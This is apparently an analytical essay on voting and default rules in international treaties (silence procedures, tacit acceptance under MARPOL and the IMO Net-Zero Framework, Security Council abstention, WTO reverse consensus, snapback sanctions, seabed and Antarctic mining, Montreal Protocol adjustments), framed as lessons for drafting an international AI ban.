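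The chair had a reasonable defence. He was short of time, as Naidu accepts, and silence would only have forwarded the text to ministers in Yaoundé, where any member could still have blocked it. But a text is harder to reopen once it has reached ministers with a recommendation. By 23 February the chair was reconsidering and leaning towards a formal meeting, because the members that had read his message within three days, including a weekend, had reacted.

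How much silence reveals about a government's views depends on the body. Each NATO ally keeps an ambassador at headquarters, and the ambassadors normally meet at least once a week, so an ally that stays silent has almost certainly considered the text. Some WTO members have no mission in Geneva, so a member that stays silent there may not have considered the text.

### Tacit and explicit acceptance

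An amendment to a treaty usually binds only the states that ratify it, and many governments take years to do so. Some technical treaties therefore allow silence to count as acceptance. One is MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, administered by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Its technical rules are in annexes, and Article 16, reproduced by InforMEA, provides two ways to bring a change to an annex into force. Under *tacit acceptance*, a change that the parties have adopted by vote enters into force unless enough of them object in time. Under *explicit acceptance*, it enters into force only after enough of them notify the IMO that they accept it.

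| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to adopt | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | The same |
| Time allowed afterwards | A period of at least ten months, which the committee sets | No limit |
| What stops the change | Objections from one third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's shipping tonnage | Too few acceptances: it needs two thirds of the parties, and they must have half the world's tonnage |
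| Entry into force | Six months after the period ends | Six months after enough parties accept |
| Who is bound | Every party that has not opted out | Only parties that have accepted |

Tacit acceptance is the default for changes to annexes. The committee can choose explicit acceptance instead when it adopts a change, but Article 16 does not specify what majority that choice requires. Entirely new annexes and changes to the convention's articles always need explicit acceptance.

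A typical resolution sets the date on which silence will count as acceptance. When the IMO committee adopted rules on collecting data about ships' fuel consumption, it decided that they would count as accepted on 1 September 2017 unless enough parties had objected by then. Shipowners therefore knew from the day of the vote when the rules would probably start to apply.

The two methods differ in how they treat parties that do nothing, even though the thresholds look like mirror images, since two thirds in favour leaves one third against. According to ENGINE, a news service on marine fuel, the 108 countries that have ratified Annex VI, on air pollution, may vote on changes to it. Suppose that 57 of them vote for an amendment, 28 vote against and 23 abstain. The amendment passes, because 57 is just over two thirds of the 85 votes. Suppose also that supporters and opponents then write to the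 IMO whenever a letter would help their side, that the abstainers never write, and that tonnage does not decide the outcome.

Under tacit acceptance, the amendment enters into force because the 28 opponents are eight short of the 36 objections needed to block it. If every government holds the same opinion but the rule is explicit acceptance, the amendment does not enter into force, because the 57 supporters are 15 short of the 72 acceptances they need.

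Tacit acceptance under MARPOL also lets individual parties opt out. Before a change to an annex enters into force, any party can declare that it does not accept the change, or that the change will not bind it without its express approval. Opting out has limited benefit in shipping, because a party that declines a change counts as a non-party for that change, and MARPOL requires its parties to treat non-parties' ships no more favourably than others. Foreign ports could therefore still apply the rule to a ship whose flag state had opted out. A country that opted out of an AI ban could avoid this kind of enforcement by training the prohibited system at home. A treaty that copied MARPOL's tacit acceptance for an AI ban would have to leave out the opt-out or find some other way to make it unattractive.

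### The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework

In October 2025, IMO members argued over which of these methods to use for the Net-Zero Framework, a set of climate rules for shipping. The framework would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel and make ships that exceeded the limit pay into a fund. The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April 2025 and held an extraordinary session in London from 14 to 17 October to consider adopting it.

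On the Wednesday, the United States asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, it called the switch a "simple way to forestall" worries about the cost to trade and accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that a slower process suited such a divided committee. China, which had backed the framework the day before, appeared to favour the switch.

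Most countries in the debate wanted to keep tacit acceptance, led by Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the EU states. They pointed out that the IMO had used it for over fifty years and that nobody had questioned it for this framework until that day. Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". According to the IMO's website, quoted in Lloyd's List, "most of the amendments adopted this way", by explicit acceptance, "never entered into force". The World Shipping Council, which represents shipping companies, warned of uncertainty lasting "years or decades".

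The opponents had a reasonable argument that the framework was too large a change for tacit acceptance. BIMCO, an association of shipowners, favours tacit acceptance, but its *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) concedes that the change was substantial. The framework would have collected vast sums, and several states doubted that MARPOL was the right treaty for an economic measure, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use it. King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* (2025) explains that some governments also objected to leaving important later rules to the IMO's secretariat. If a new annex needs explicit acceptance, it is fair to ask why a new chapter imposing a worldwide charge on emissions should not.

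The complaint about stifling debate is weaker, since tacit acceptance starts only after a debate and a two-thirds vote, and then leaves ten months for objections. Switching to explicit acceptance would also have disrupted the framework's fixed dates, which BIMCO explains began right after the sixteen months of tacit acceptance. Nobody could have known when the framework would enter into force, and some of its requirements might have applied retroactively. A committee that wanted explicit acceptance should have chosen it before drafting the dates.

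The choice also determined which governments would have to identify themselves. A week before the vote, the United States had outlined possible measures against countries that supported the framework. Under explicit acceptance, 72 governments would each have had to send the IMO a written acceptance, and the IMO would have had to notify all the other parties of each one. Under tacit acceptance, supporters could stay silent after the vote, and only objectors would have to write to the IMO. That difference matters a lot to a small country that trades with the United States, and an AI ban could expose governments to the same kind of pressure.

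The committee never settled the question. Its chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, said that most members favoured the existing method, but he sent the matter to a drafting group. The *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the group left both options in the text. On the Friday, delegates were due to vote first on the acceptance method and then on adoption. Brazil asked for the vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. According to Seas At Risk, an environmental group, the IMO's lawyers ruled that the motion to adjourn came first because it was procedural.

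The motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that 21 countries abstained, among them Greece and Cyprus, and eight did not attend. Singapore said that the IMO needed more time. Brazil replied that adjourning amounted to "saying no to the measures", because all the dates would need revision. The delay moved the earliest entry into force to 1 March 2028, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025).

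Opponents of the framework could therefore postpone its adoption without winning the argument about silence. Adoption required two thirds of the votes, but adjournment required only a simple majority, 54 of the 106 cast. Lloyd's List's count of the adjournment vote covers 135 countries, and only the 108 parties to Annex VI can vote on changes to it, so at least 27 of the countries counted would have had no vote on adoption.

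We cannot predict from the 57 votes to adjourn what would have happened after adoption. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) notes that some of the countries that voted to adjourn had backed the framework in April. Seas At Risk attributes some of the votes to political or economic pressure, or to confusion about what each vote would do. A University College London readout, in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, says the causes of the shift since April are difficult to separate. If most of the 57 were firm opponents with a right to object, they could have defeated the framework even under tacit acceptance, where 36 objections were enough to block it. If many only wanted more time, they might have let it enter into force by saying nothing. The committee did not adopt the framework under either method, so neither possibility was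 tested. Both sides evidently expected the acceptance method to matter, since they spent three days of a four-day session fighting over it or over ways to avoid the vote.

In May 2026 the committee set up a working group, and members could propose new changes to the draft, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026). The group finished in November without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued that Annex VI could not contain mandatory payments. The IMO had set aside 4 December to resume the extraordinary session and vote, but the regular committee used that day for its own talks.

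On 4 December 2026, members deferred adoption for the second time. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, takes the opposite view in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), warning that countries pursuing consensus may trade away what they had already agreed.

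Some of that trading has begun. Members approved an outline for a new legal text, which is to be negotiated in April 2027. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline is weaker than the framework in several respects, including an option for companies to invest in projects and earn a return instead of paying into the fund. Tonga feared that the outline would only delay the major fights until the next session. One of those fights could again be over whether silence counts as acceptance. When ENGINE examined the procedure in April 2026, a policy officer at the campaign group Opportunity Green expected a separate vote on whether acceptance should be tacit or explicit, before any vote on adoption. BIMCO insists that the adjournment set no precedent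 for changing the method of acceptance.

### Abstention in the Security Council

IMO members argued openly about replacing one rule with the other, whereas the permanent members of the UN Security Council made such a change through practice, without amending the UN Charter. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires nine yes votes for a decision of substance, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). On its face, this is an affirmation-based rule for those five states, since a member that abstains has not obviously concurred. The equally authentic French text is stricter still, because it refers to the votes of *all* the permanent members.

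In practice, however, the Security Council almost from the start did not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. In April 1946 the Soviet Union disliked a resolution on Franco's Spain but did not want to block it, so it abstained. Its delegate added that this should set no precedent, but it did. Permanent members found it useful to let a resolution pass without endorsing it, and successive presidents of the Council declared such resolutions adopted.

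South Africa challenged this in 1971. The Council had asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, which the UN considered illegal. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected the argument, finding that the Council's members, and the permanent ones in particular, had consistently held that a voluntary abstention does not block a decision, and that UN members generally had accepted this. To stop a resolution, a permanent member had to vote against it. The Court also observed that the practice had continued unchanged after 1965, when states amended Article 27 to raise the number of votes required from seven to nine. The amendment changed the paragraph containing the word "concurring" but kept that word.

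The Security Council's rule combines absence of objection with express agreement. A permanent member can veto a resolution only by voting against it, so in December 1973 the Council was able to adopt a resolution on a Middle East peace conference without a yes vote from any permanent member. But a resolution also needs nine yes votes, so it would fail if all fifteen members abstained.

WTO members have almost stopped using the vote that their treaty provides, so practice there has strengthened a veto, whereas in the Security Council it weakened one. A drafter cannot entirely prevent practice from changing a veto, but can make it harder by avoiding words like "concurring" and "agreement". If abstainers are not meant to block a decision, the clause can provide that it passes "unless a permanent member votes against". If they are, the clause can list the members that must vote yes and add that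 an abstention or an absence counts as a refusal.

### Notice, quorum, objectors and reasons

A clause that counts silence as a yes first needs a notice period. The UN allowed at least 72 hours, the WTO chair ten days and MARPOL at least ten months. During the Kosovo crisis, NATO's ambassadors normally decided within 48 hours. These periods differ so much partly because some texts take longer to review. A ministry can clear a declaration of solidarity in three days, but it would need far longer to work out which of its country's laboratories a definition of superintelligence covers. Ten months would be too long in an emergency, so a drafter might set two periods and require the chair to justify using the shorter one.

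The clause should also state when the period for objections begins. The UN's letters enclosed the English text, and the other official languages were supposed to be available online at the same time. But the procedure allowed an exception in extraordinary circumstances. In that case, some delegations would have lost part of their three days to translation.

A silence procedure has no natural quorum because there is no meeting at which to count members. In principle, the General Assembly could have adopted a resolution in 2020 that no member had opened. A simple remedy is to require members to confirm receipt. For example, the parties might adopt a proposal on the sixtieth day if two thirds of them had confirmed receipt and none had objected. Confirming receipt does not express agreement, so a government in Greece's position could do it without embarrassment, and the chair would know that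 most of the silence was deliberate. But members that dislike a proposal could then also block it by refusing to confirm that they had seen it. Letting the secretariat record proof of delivery instead would prevent this, but it would give less evidence of who had read the text.

The rules should also state who may break silence and how many objections are needed. At NATO, and in the Assembly during the pandemic, any single member could block a decision by objecting. MARPOL requires objections from a third of the parties or from parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, so a group of countries with very large ship registries could meet the threshold with far fewer than a third of the parties. The rules should define who can object as carefully as they set the threshold, including whether a state can object if it has not ratified the treaty or has lost its vote over unpaid dues. They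 should also prevent members from moving a blocked decision to a committee on which the objector does not sit, as NATO allies did in 2003.

None of these procedures requires an objector to give reasons. MARPOL requires only written notice to the secretary-general. The UN's instructions let the president send objections to the draft's sponsors for further talks, but a sponsor can do little with an objection that gives no reasons. Requiring reasons would help to repair the text, but it would also burden small delegations, which would have to write a legal argument in the same few days they were struggling to read the proposal. A drafter could require a short statement of grounds, allow the objector an extra week to supply it, and count the objection from the moment it arrives, whether or not anyone finds the grounds convincing.

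## Choosing what happens when no decision is reached

A consensus rule gives a veto to whoever prefers the default outcome. If a drafter reverses the default, so that members must agree to end a measure rather than to start it, the veto passes from the measure's opponents to its supporters.

A member can use this veto even if it dislikes the default. It only has to prefer the default to the current proposal, or be willing to risk the default in the hope of a better offer.

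### Unanimity as protection

The best-known case for requiring everyone's consent is in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Economists had long studied the burdens that private behaviour imposes on other people. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that collective decisions also impose burdens on whoever loses the vote.

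Suppose many owners drill into one pool of oil, so each owner's drilling leaves less for the rest. An owner with unusually modern equipment may want a common limit on drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, it can choose ones that suit its own older equipment, and he has to accept them without compensation. Only a rule that requires every owner to agree guarantees that the group will not impose costs on him.

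Buchanan and Tullock thought useful changes could still pass under a unanimity rule, because those who gain can pay those who lose. If a factory's smoke dirties the neighbourhood, the residents could pay a tax that helps the owners install a smoke-abatement machine, and everyone could vote for the scheme. If no such scheme could win everyone's consent, they concluded, the harm was "only apparent and not real". This reasoning leaves out the time and effort of bargaining. Once they included these, they accepted that a rational person would settle for less than unanimity on some matters, because agreement becomes rapidly harder to reach as more people have to consent.

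The political scientist Douglas Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), argued that a right of consent for everyone is logically impossible. When people disagree, failing to decide also has consequences that somebody has to live with. If residents and a factory cannot agree about its smoke, the smoke continues without the residents' consent. In Rae's own example, strict consent entitles him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat instead of feeding somebody else's sick child.

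The factory example also shows how much depends on the default. If the factory may emit smoke until everyone agrees otherwise, the residents must pay to stop it. If it needs everyone's agreement to emit smoke, the owners must pay for permission. Both arrangements require unanimity and allow the kind of bargain that Buchanan and Tullock had in mind, but a neighbourhood too poor to pay gets smoke under the first and either clean air or compensation under the second.

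Earlier advocates of unanimity assumed different defaults. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell called for unanimous consent for public spending. Rae reads him as requiring it to continue spending as well as to increase it, so a single dissenter could end an existing programme. Rae's footnotes mention an Indiana congressman, Landgrebe, who claimed to have voted against every non-military appropriation in the Congress of 1971–72. Under such a rule, he could have closed most of the civilian government by himself.

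Buchanan and Tullock are right that unanimity protects people from new collective decisions, but it leaves them exposed to whatever happens when no decision is reached. Which danger matters more depends on the subject. Rae showed in 1969 that majority rule serves people best if an unwanted decision harms them as much as the lack of a wanted one. Unanimity does better only if the unwanted decision is much worse. Governments considering an AI ban would disagree about which harm is greater, since some fear the technology and others fear going without it.

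### Panel reports and the empty Appellate Body

In 1995, the WTO reversed the default for adopting rulings in trade disputes. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts writes a report, which becomes binding only when the membership adopts it. Under the earlier GATT system, adoption required consensus, and by default the dispute stayed unresolved. The consensus had to include the losing country, so that country could block the ruling against it. The European Community did this in 1993 and 1994 with two reports against its import rules for bananas.

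Since 1995 the WTO has used *reverse consensus*, under which a proposal takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, must adopt a panel report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. Adoption is practically automatic because the party that won the dispute would have to agree to reject the report.

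Members kept ordinary consensus for appointing the judges of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panel reports. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the United States began in 2017 to refuse new appointments until members dealt with its complaints about the judges' conduct. The judges serve four-year terms, so opponents of the court could shrink it by waiting for those terms to end. By December 2019 it had fewer than the three judges it needs to hear an appeal.

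The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) summarises a meeting on 24 November 2026 that illustrates both rules. Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its products, and the United States objected. That objection works only once, because reverse consensus applies at the next meeting that considers the request, and the panel then goes ahead unless Brazil itself agrees to drop it. Colombia, speaking for 132 members, also proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States objected to that too, and can keep doing so indefinitely.

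| Motion | If one member refuses to agree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a panel report (before 1995) | There is no binding ruling | The country that lost |
| Reject a panel report (since 1995) | The ruling becomes binding | The country that won |
| Appoint an appeal judge | The seat stays empty | A country that wants no appeal court |

The lack of judges on the appeals court has partly undone the 1995 reform. A losing country can still appeal, and members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. With nobody to hear it, the appeal stays open, so the loser can again block the report unless it has joined the arrangement under which some members send their appeals to arbitration. The drafters reversed the default for adopting rulings but not for appointing judges.

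Steptoe argues that ministers could appoint judges by vote over an American objection. The consensus requirement for disputes binds the General Council when it meets as the Dispute Settlement Body, but the treaty does not extend it to the Ministerial Conference, which by default decides by majority. Steptoe concedes that the point is debatable, and no member had formally proposed such a vote when the firm was writing. The firm suggests that many governments dislike the American veto but do not want to weaken their own.

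### The lapsed ban on e-commerce duties

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films. The ban was a political commitment that no member could enforce through a WTO dispute, and ministers had to renew it at their conferences, roughly every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces how renewal became harder as digital trade grew and some developing countries began to worry about lost tariff revenue.

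In 2022 ministers added an explicit sunset clause, under which the ban would end by 31 March 2024 unless they or the General Council extended it. In 2024 they extended it until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The new text no longer mentioned renewal.

At the WTO conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, the ban on e-commerce tariffs would end by default unless it was renewed. The United States first asked for a permanent ban and later for one that lasted until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye would accept a two-year renewal, as in the past. India and South Africa had wanted the ban to expire but stopped insisting on that. Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) quotes the conference chair as saying "we ran out of time". The ban lapsed after 28 years.

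The American government blamed the two holdouts. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members had agreed to the date in 2030 and that Brazil and Türkiye "would rather let it lapse". But Brazil and Türkiye objected only to the length of the renewal, and the United States could also have saved the ban by accepting two years. Delegates from small countries, quoted anonymously in Ravi Kanth's *MC14* (2026), thought a two-year extension would have passed with little controversy.

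None of these three governments had asked for the ban to end. The members that wanted the freedom to charge duties got it without having to object.

In May 2026 Türkiye announced that it would not block a temporary extension, but members still did not agree on one. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the Council ended its October meeting with the ban still lapsed. At the end of November the director-general said that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

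Smaller groups have meanwhile restored the ban among themselves. Jose counts 23 members that promised not to charge one another duties from 8 May 2026. The separate e-commerce agreement, which still lacks WTO status, contains a similar promise that its members expect to be permanent. No rule covering all members now prevents other countries from charging duties, but Jose does not expect them to start immediately because collecting the duties would be difficult.

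### Sanctions that stay and sanctions that return

The UN Security Council can order all states to stop trading with a country. If the order has no end date, the Council can lift it only by passing another resolution under the same voting rule. In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron called this a "reverse veto", because one permanent member can keep sanctions in force even if the other fourteen Council members want to end them.

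Iraq was the main example. The Council imposed a trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Later in the decade France, Russia and China came to favour easing or ending it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Council lifted the embargo only in May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown the Iraqi government. Because the sanctions continued unless the Council agreed to lift them, the default favoured the two governments that wanted to keep them.

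In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers and the EU, and the Council agreed in resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions. Here the drafters faced the opposite problem, because Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran later broke the deal. They therefore included a procedure known as *snapback* (UN News, 2025). If a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief, rather than on one to reimpose sanctions. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

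France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in late August 2025. On 19 September, the Security Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025). Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the deal by six months, but this failed by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

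If the Council had instead voted on reimposing the sanctions, and every member had held the same view, the nine opponents of relief would have provided exactly the nine votes needed to pass a resolution. Russia or China could then have vetoed it. Under resolution 2231, Russia and China needed five more votes to keep the relief in place, and even then Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes snapback as a mechanism that "cannot be blocked". More precisely, the mechanism transferred the veto from the countries that might have blocked sanctions to the countries that wanted them.

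### Mining the seabed and Antarctica

Two treaties on mining have opposite defaults. An applicant that wants to explore or mine part of the ocean floor submits a plan of work to the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of elected experts, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the 36-member Council.

The original 1982 Law of the Sea Convention already favoured the applicant. If a Council member still objected to a recommended plan after conciliation, the plan went ahead unless the Council rejected it by a consensus that excluded the states making or sponsoring the application. A 1994 agreement on implementing the convention changed the rule so that the Council approves a recommended plan unless two thirds of the members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each chamber. If the Council does not decide within a set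 period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

The chambers make rejection harder than a two-thirds requirement alone would. Large mineral consumers, large investors in seabed mining and large mineral exporters each have a chamber of four members, and developing countries elected to the other seats form a bigger one. If all 36 members vote, rejection requires 24 votes, including at least three from each of the small chambers. Two members of the same small chamber could therefore prevent the rejection of a plan that the other 34 members wanted to reject.

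If the Commission does not recommend a plan, the plan instead fails unless the Council approves it under its ordinary rule for matters of substance. The Commission can decide by a simple majority when its experts disagree, so one expert's vote could determine whether supporters or opponents of mining need a supermajority in the Council. Governments worried about mining therefore have a strong reason to care who sits on the Commission.

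More than thirty governments want a moratorium or a pause on deep-sea mining. Those on the Council can block the mining rules, which need consensus, but the 1994 agreement limits that veto. A state whose companies intend to apply for a mining licence can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider an application, even without finished rules. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. Governments disagree about whether the Council must approve such an application or can reject it.

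In Antarctica, the default is no mining. Article 7 of the 1991 Madrid Protocol prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no end date, though people often describe it as expiring in 2048. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol entered into force, any Consultative Party (a state with a vote in Antarctic affairs) can ask for a conference to review the protocol. If nobody asks, or the conference fails, the ban continues.

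Article 25 makes the ban hard to lift even at such a conference:

- A majority of the parties must adopt the change, including three quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991.
- Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties must then ratify it, including every one of those 26.
- A binding legal regime must be in force that contains an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and, if so, on what conditions.

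All of the 26 states must expressly ratify a change, so any of them can keep the ban by doing nothing. The parties must also have a replacement regime, so they cannot delete the ban and leave mining unregulated. Before 2048, an amendment needs the agreement of all the Consultative Parties.

The same kind of veto had earlier stopped an attempt to regulate mining in Antarctica. In 1988 the treaty states finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. It could not enter into force without Australia and France, which both claim Antarctic territory, and in 1989 both refused to ratify it. The parties negotiated the Madrid Protocol instead. Opponents of mining had to keep refusing to ratify the convention, but under the protocol, governments that want to allow mining must get the consent of all 26.

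Under the protocol, if a majority at a review conference adopts a change to the mining ban but the change has not entered into force within three years, any party can give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. The United States insisted on an exit of this kind before it would sign. A single state can therefore keep the ban in the treaty, but the other parties can eventually leave.

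### Three ways to set the default

A drafter can make a prohibition last until members end it, make it lapse unless they renew it, or let them suspend it on terms that bring it back automatically. The choice changes who holds the veto, and each design can fail in its own way.

| Design | If members cannot agree | Who holds the veto | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts until ended | The measure continues | Members that want to keep it | It outlives the reasons for it |
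| Lapses unless renewed | The measure ends | Members that want to end it | Its supporters have to pay for each renewal |
| Returns automatically | The suspended measure comes back after a valid complaint | Members entitled to complain | States dispute whether the complaint was valid |

A measure without an end date suits members that fear the group's resolve will weaken, but it also lets a single member demand something in return for ending it. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of two airliners, one American and one French. By August 2003 Libya had agreed to pay the families of the victims of the American flight, and the United Kingdom proposed lifting the sanctions. France threatened to veto the proposal because the families of those killed on the French flight had accepted a far smaller settlement. Libya agreed to pay them more, and the Council lifted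 the sanctions in September.

France's demand seems fair, but the method would have worked equally well for an unfair one. Alexander Hamilton foresaw the problem in a passage from the *Federalist* essays that Rae quotes. He imagined a country at war whose ally wanted to keep fighting after the country itself needed peace. If a small minority could block a peace, he warned, the ally could get its way much more easily through bribes and intrigues.

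States that cannot end a measure may stop obeying it. In 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the air embargo on Libya unless the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a trial of the bombing suspects in a neutral country. The two governments agreed to such a trial that August. As a remedy, Caron proposed writing an easier voting rule for ending a measure into the resolution that creates it. The permanent members would have to give up a veto in advance, but they would not yet know which of them would later want to use it.

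A sunset clause is attractive mainly because it forces members to reconsider a measure. It can also apply to some measures and not others. The Security Council's sanctions on Mali had to be renewed every year, and a Russian veto ended them in August 2023. Its sanctions on North Korea have no end date and remain in force. When Russia disagreed with other members over them in March 2024, it could end only the panel of experts that monitored them, by vetoing the panel's renewal.

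Supporters of a ban that must be renewed need everyone's consent each time, so other members can ask for something in return. Jose describes the e-commerce ban as a recurring point of leverage in wider negotiations. Until the final days of the 2022 conference, India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block its extension. In Yaoundé, according to Kanth, Türkiye wanted progress on agriculture and other subjects in exchange for an extension of more than two years. An African delegate told him that some small countries knew they were too weak to block the renewal in the end but "played hard to extract something of value".

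This is not necessarily an abuse, since the United States wanted the ban far more than many of these countries did, and a small delegation has few other chances to make a large one listen. Buchanan and Tullock would recognise the exchange as compensation. But the bargain can fail even when almost everyone wants the measure to continue, as it did in Yaoundé. The ban had also lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, which collapsed over other subjects before members renewed it. Members had no particular quarrel over the ban on either occasion.

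A drafter can reduce this risk by having members decide whether to renew the measure before they decide for how long. If they agreed to renew it but could not agree on a period, it would continue for a fixed time, say two years. Under such a clause, the United States, Brazil and Türkiye could all have accepted renewal in Yaoundé and continued arguing about 2030 afterwards. Any member still holding out for a concession would have had to oppose renewal openly. Taking the decision at a separate meeting some months before the deadline would also help, so that a failed conference did not end the measure by accident.

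Drafters should also look for sunset clauses they did not mean to write. The founders of the WTO's Appellate Body presumably limited the judges' terms to keep the court accountable and bring in new people. Because each replacement needed consensus, the limit also let any WTO member close the court by blocking appointments.

Automatic return makes it safer to suspend a measure, since members that worry about a relapse do not have to win another vote. But members can still dispute whether the return has been validly triggered. In August 2020 the United States tried to bring back UN sanctions on Iran, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant in the nuclear deal, although it had left the deal two years earlier. Nearly all the other Security Council members rejected this argument, and the Council's president took no action.

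The three European governments had a much better claim in 2025, because they had never left the deal. According to the UN's account of the September vote, Russia still argued that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for snapback and called the Europeans "chronic violators" of their own commitments. At the meeting a week later, also summarised by the UN, one Council member stressed that all states had to comply with the returning sanctions, but Russia, China and Iran have refused to recognise them. Automatic return therefore settled the Council's decision but could not make governments that rejected that decision carry it out.

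A further difficulty was that the snapback power was due to expire in October 2025, according to Axios, so the Europeans had to use it within weeks or lose it. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to nuclear inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association. The two sides did not reach a deal on those terms. With a later expiry date, the Europeans might have waited, although Iran would have had less reason to negotiate in the meantime.

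A clause on automatic return should therefore name the parties that can trigger it and state whether a party loses that right when it leaves the agreement. It should describe the breach and the evidence required, and have someone other than the accuser and the accused rule on disputed complaints. It should also set a deadline for that ruling and state what happens if none is made in time. Otherwise the side that benefits from the suspension can block the measure's return by prolonging the argument about whether the breach took place.

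## Adding a binding supermajority: the Montreal Protocol's adjustments

A rule that needs everyone's agreement gives somebody a veto, however drafters set the default. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 contains one of the few global rules that let a large majority change what states must do and bind the minority too. The Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets its 198 parties (197 states and the European Union) make an *adjustment*, which changes the controls on an already listed substance and binds all parties without ratification.

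### From assessment to obligation

The parties must base an adjustment on the assessments that Article 6 of the Protocol requires at least every four years, in which panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the remaining steps. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At that meeting the parties must "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus". If they have exhausted those efforts, they may vote "as a last resort". The proposal then needs the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, and that majority must also meet a second condition about which parties it includes.

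The article does not specify who decides that the efforts are exhausted. An opponent could therefore argue that a vote is premature, and the meeting would have to settle that question first.

After adoption, the UN secretary-general notifies the parties, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months later. Under tacit acceptance, enough objections can still stop a change at this stage, but an adjustment is already final. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, points out that the Protocol also forbids reservations, so an adjustment binds even a state that voted against it. That state can avoid being bound only by withdrawing from the whole treaty, which takes effect a year after it gives notice. It would normally be bound by the new rule for some months before leaving, although many adjustments set limits that begin years later.

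### The second condition

The original text, which the Ozone Secretariat also reproduces, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. A few heavy consumers that together accounted for more than half of that total could therefore have blocked an adjustment. Because the total covered all parties, even a heavy consumer that abstained or did not attend made the 50% threshold harder to reach.

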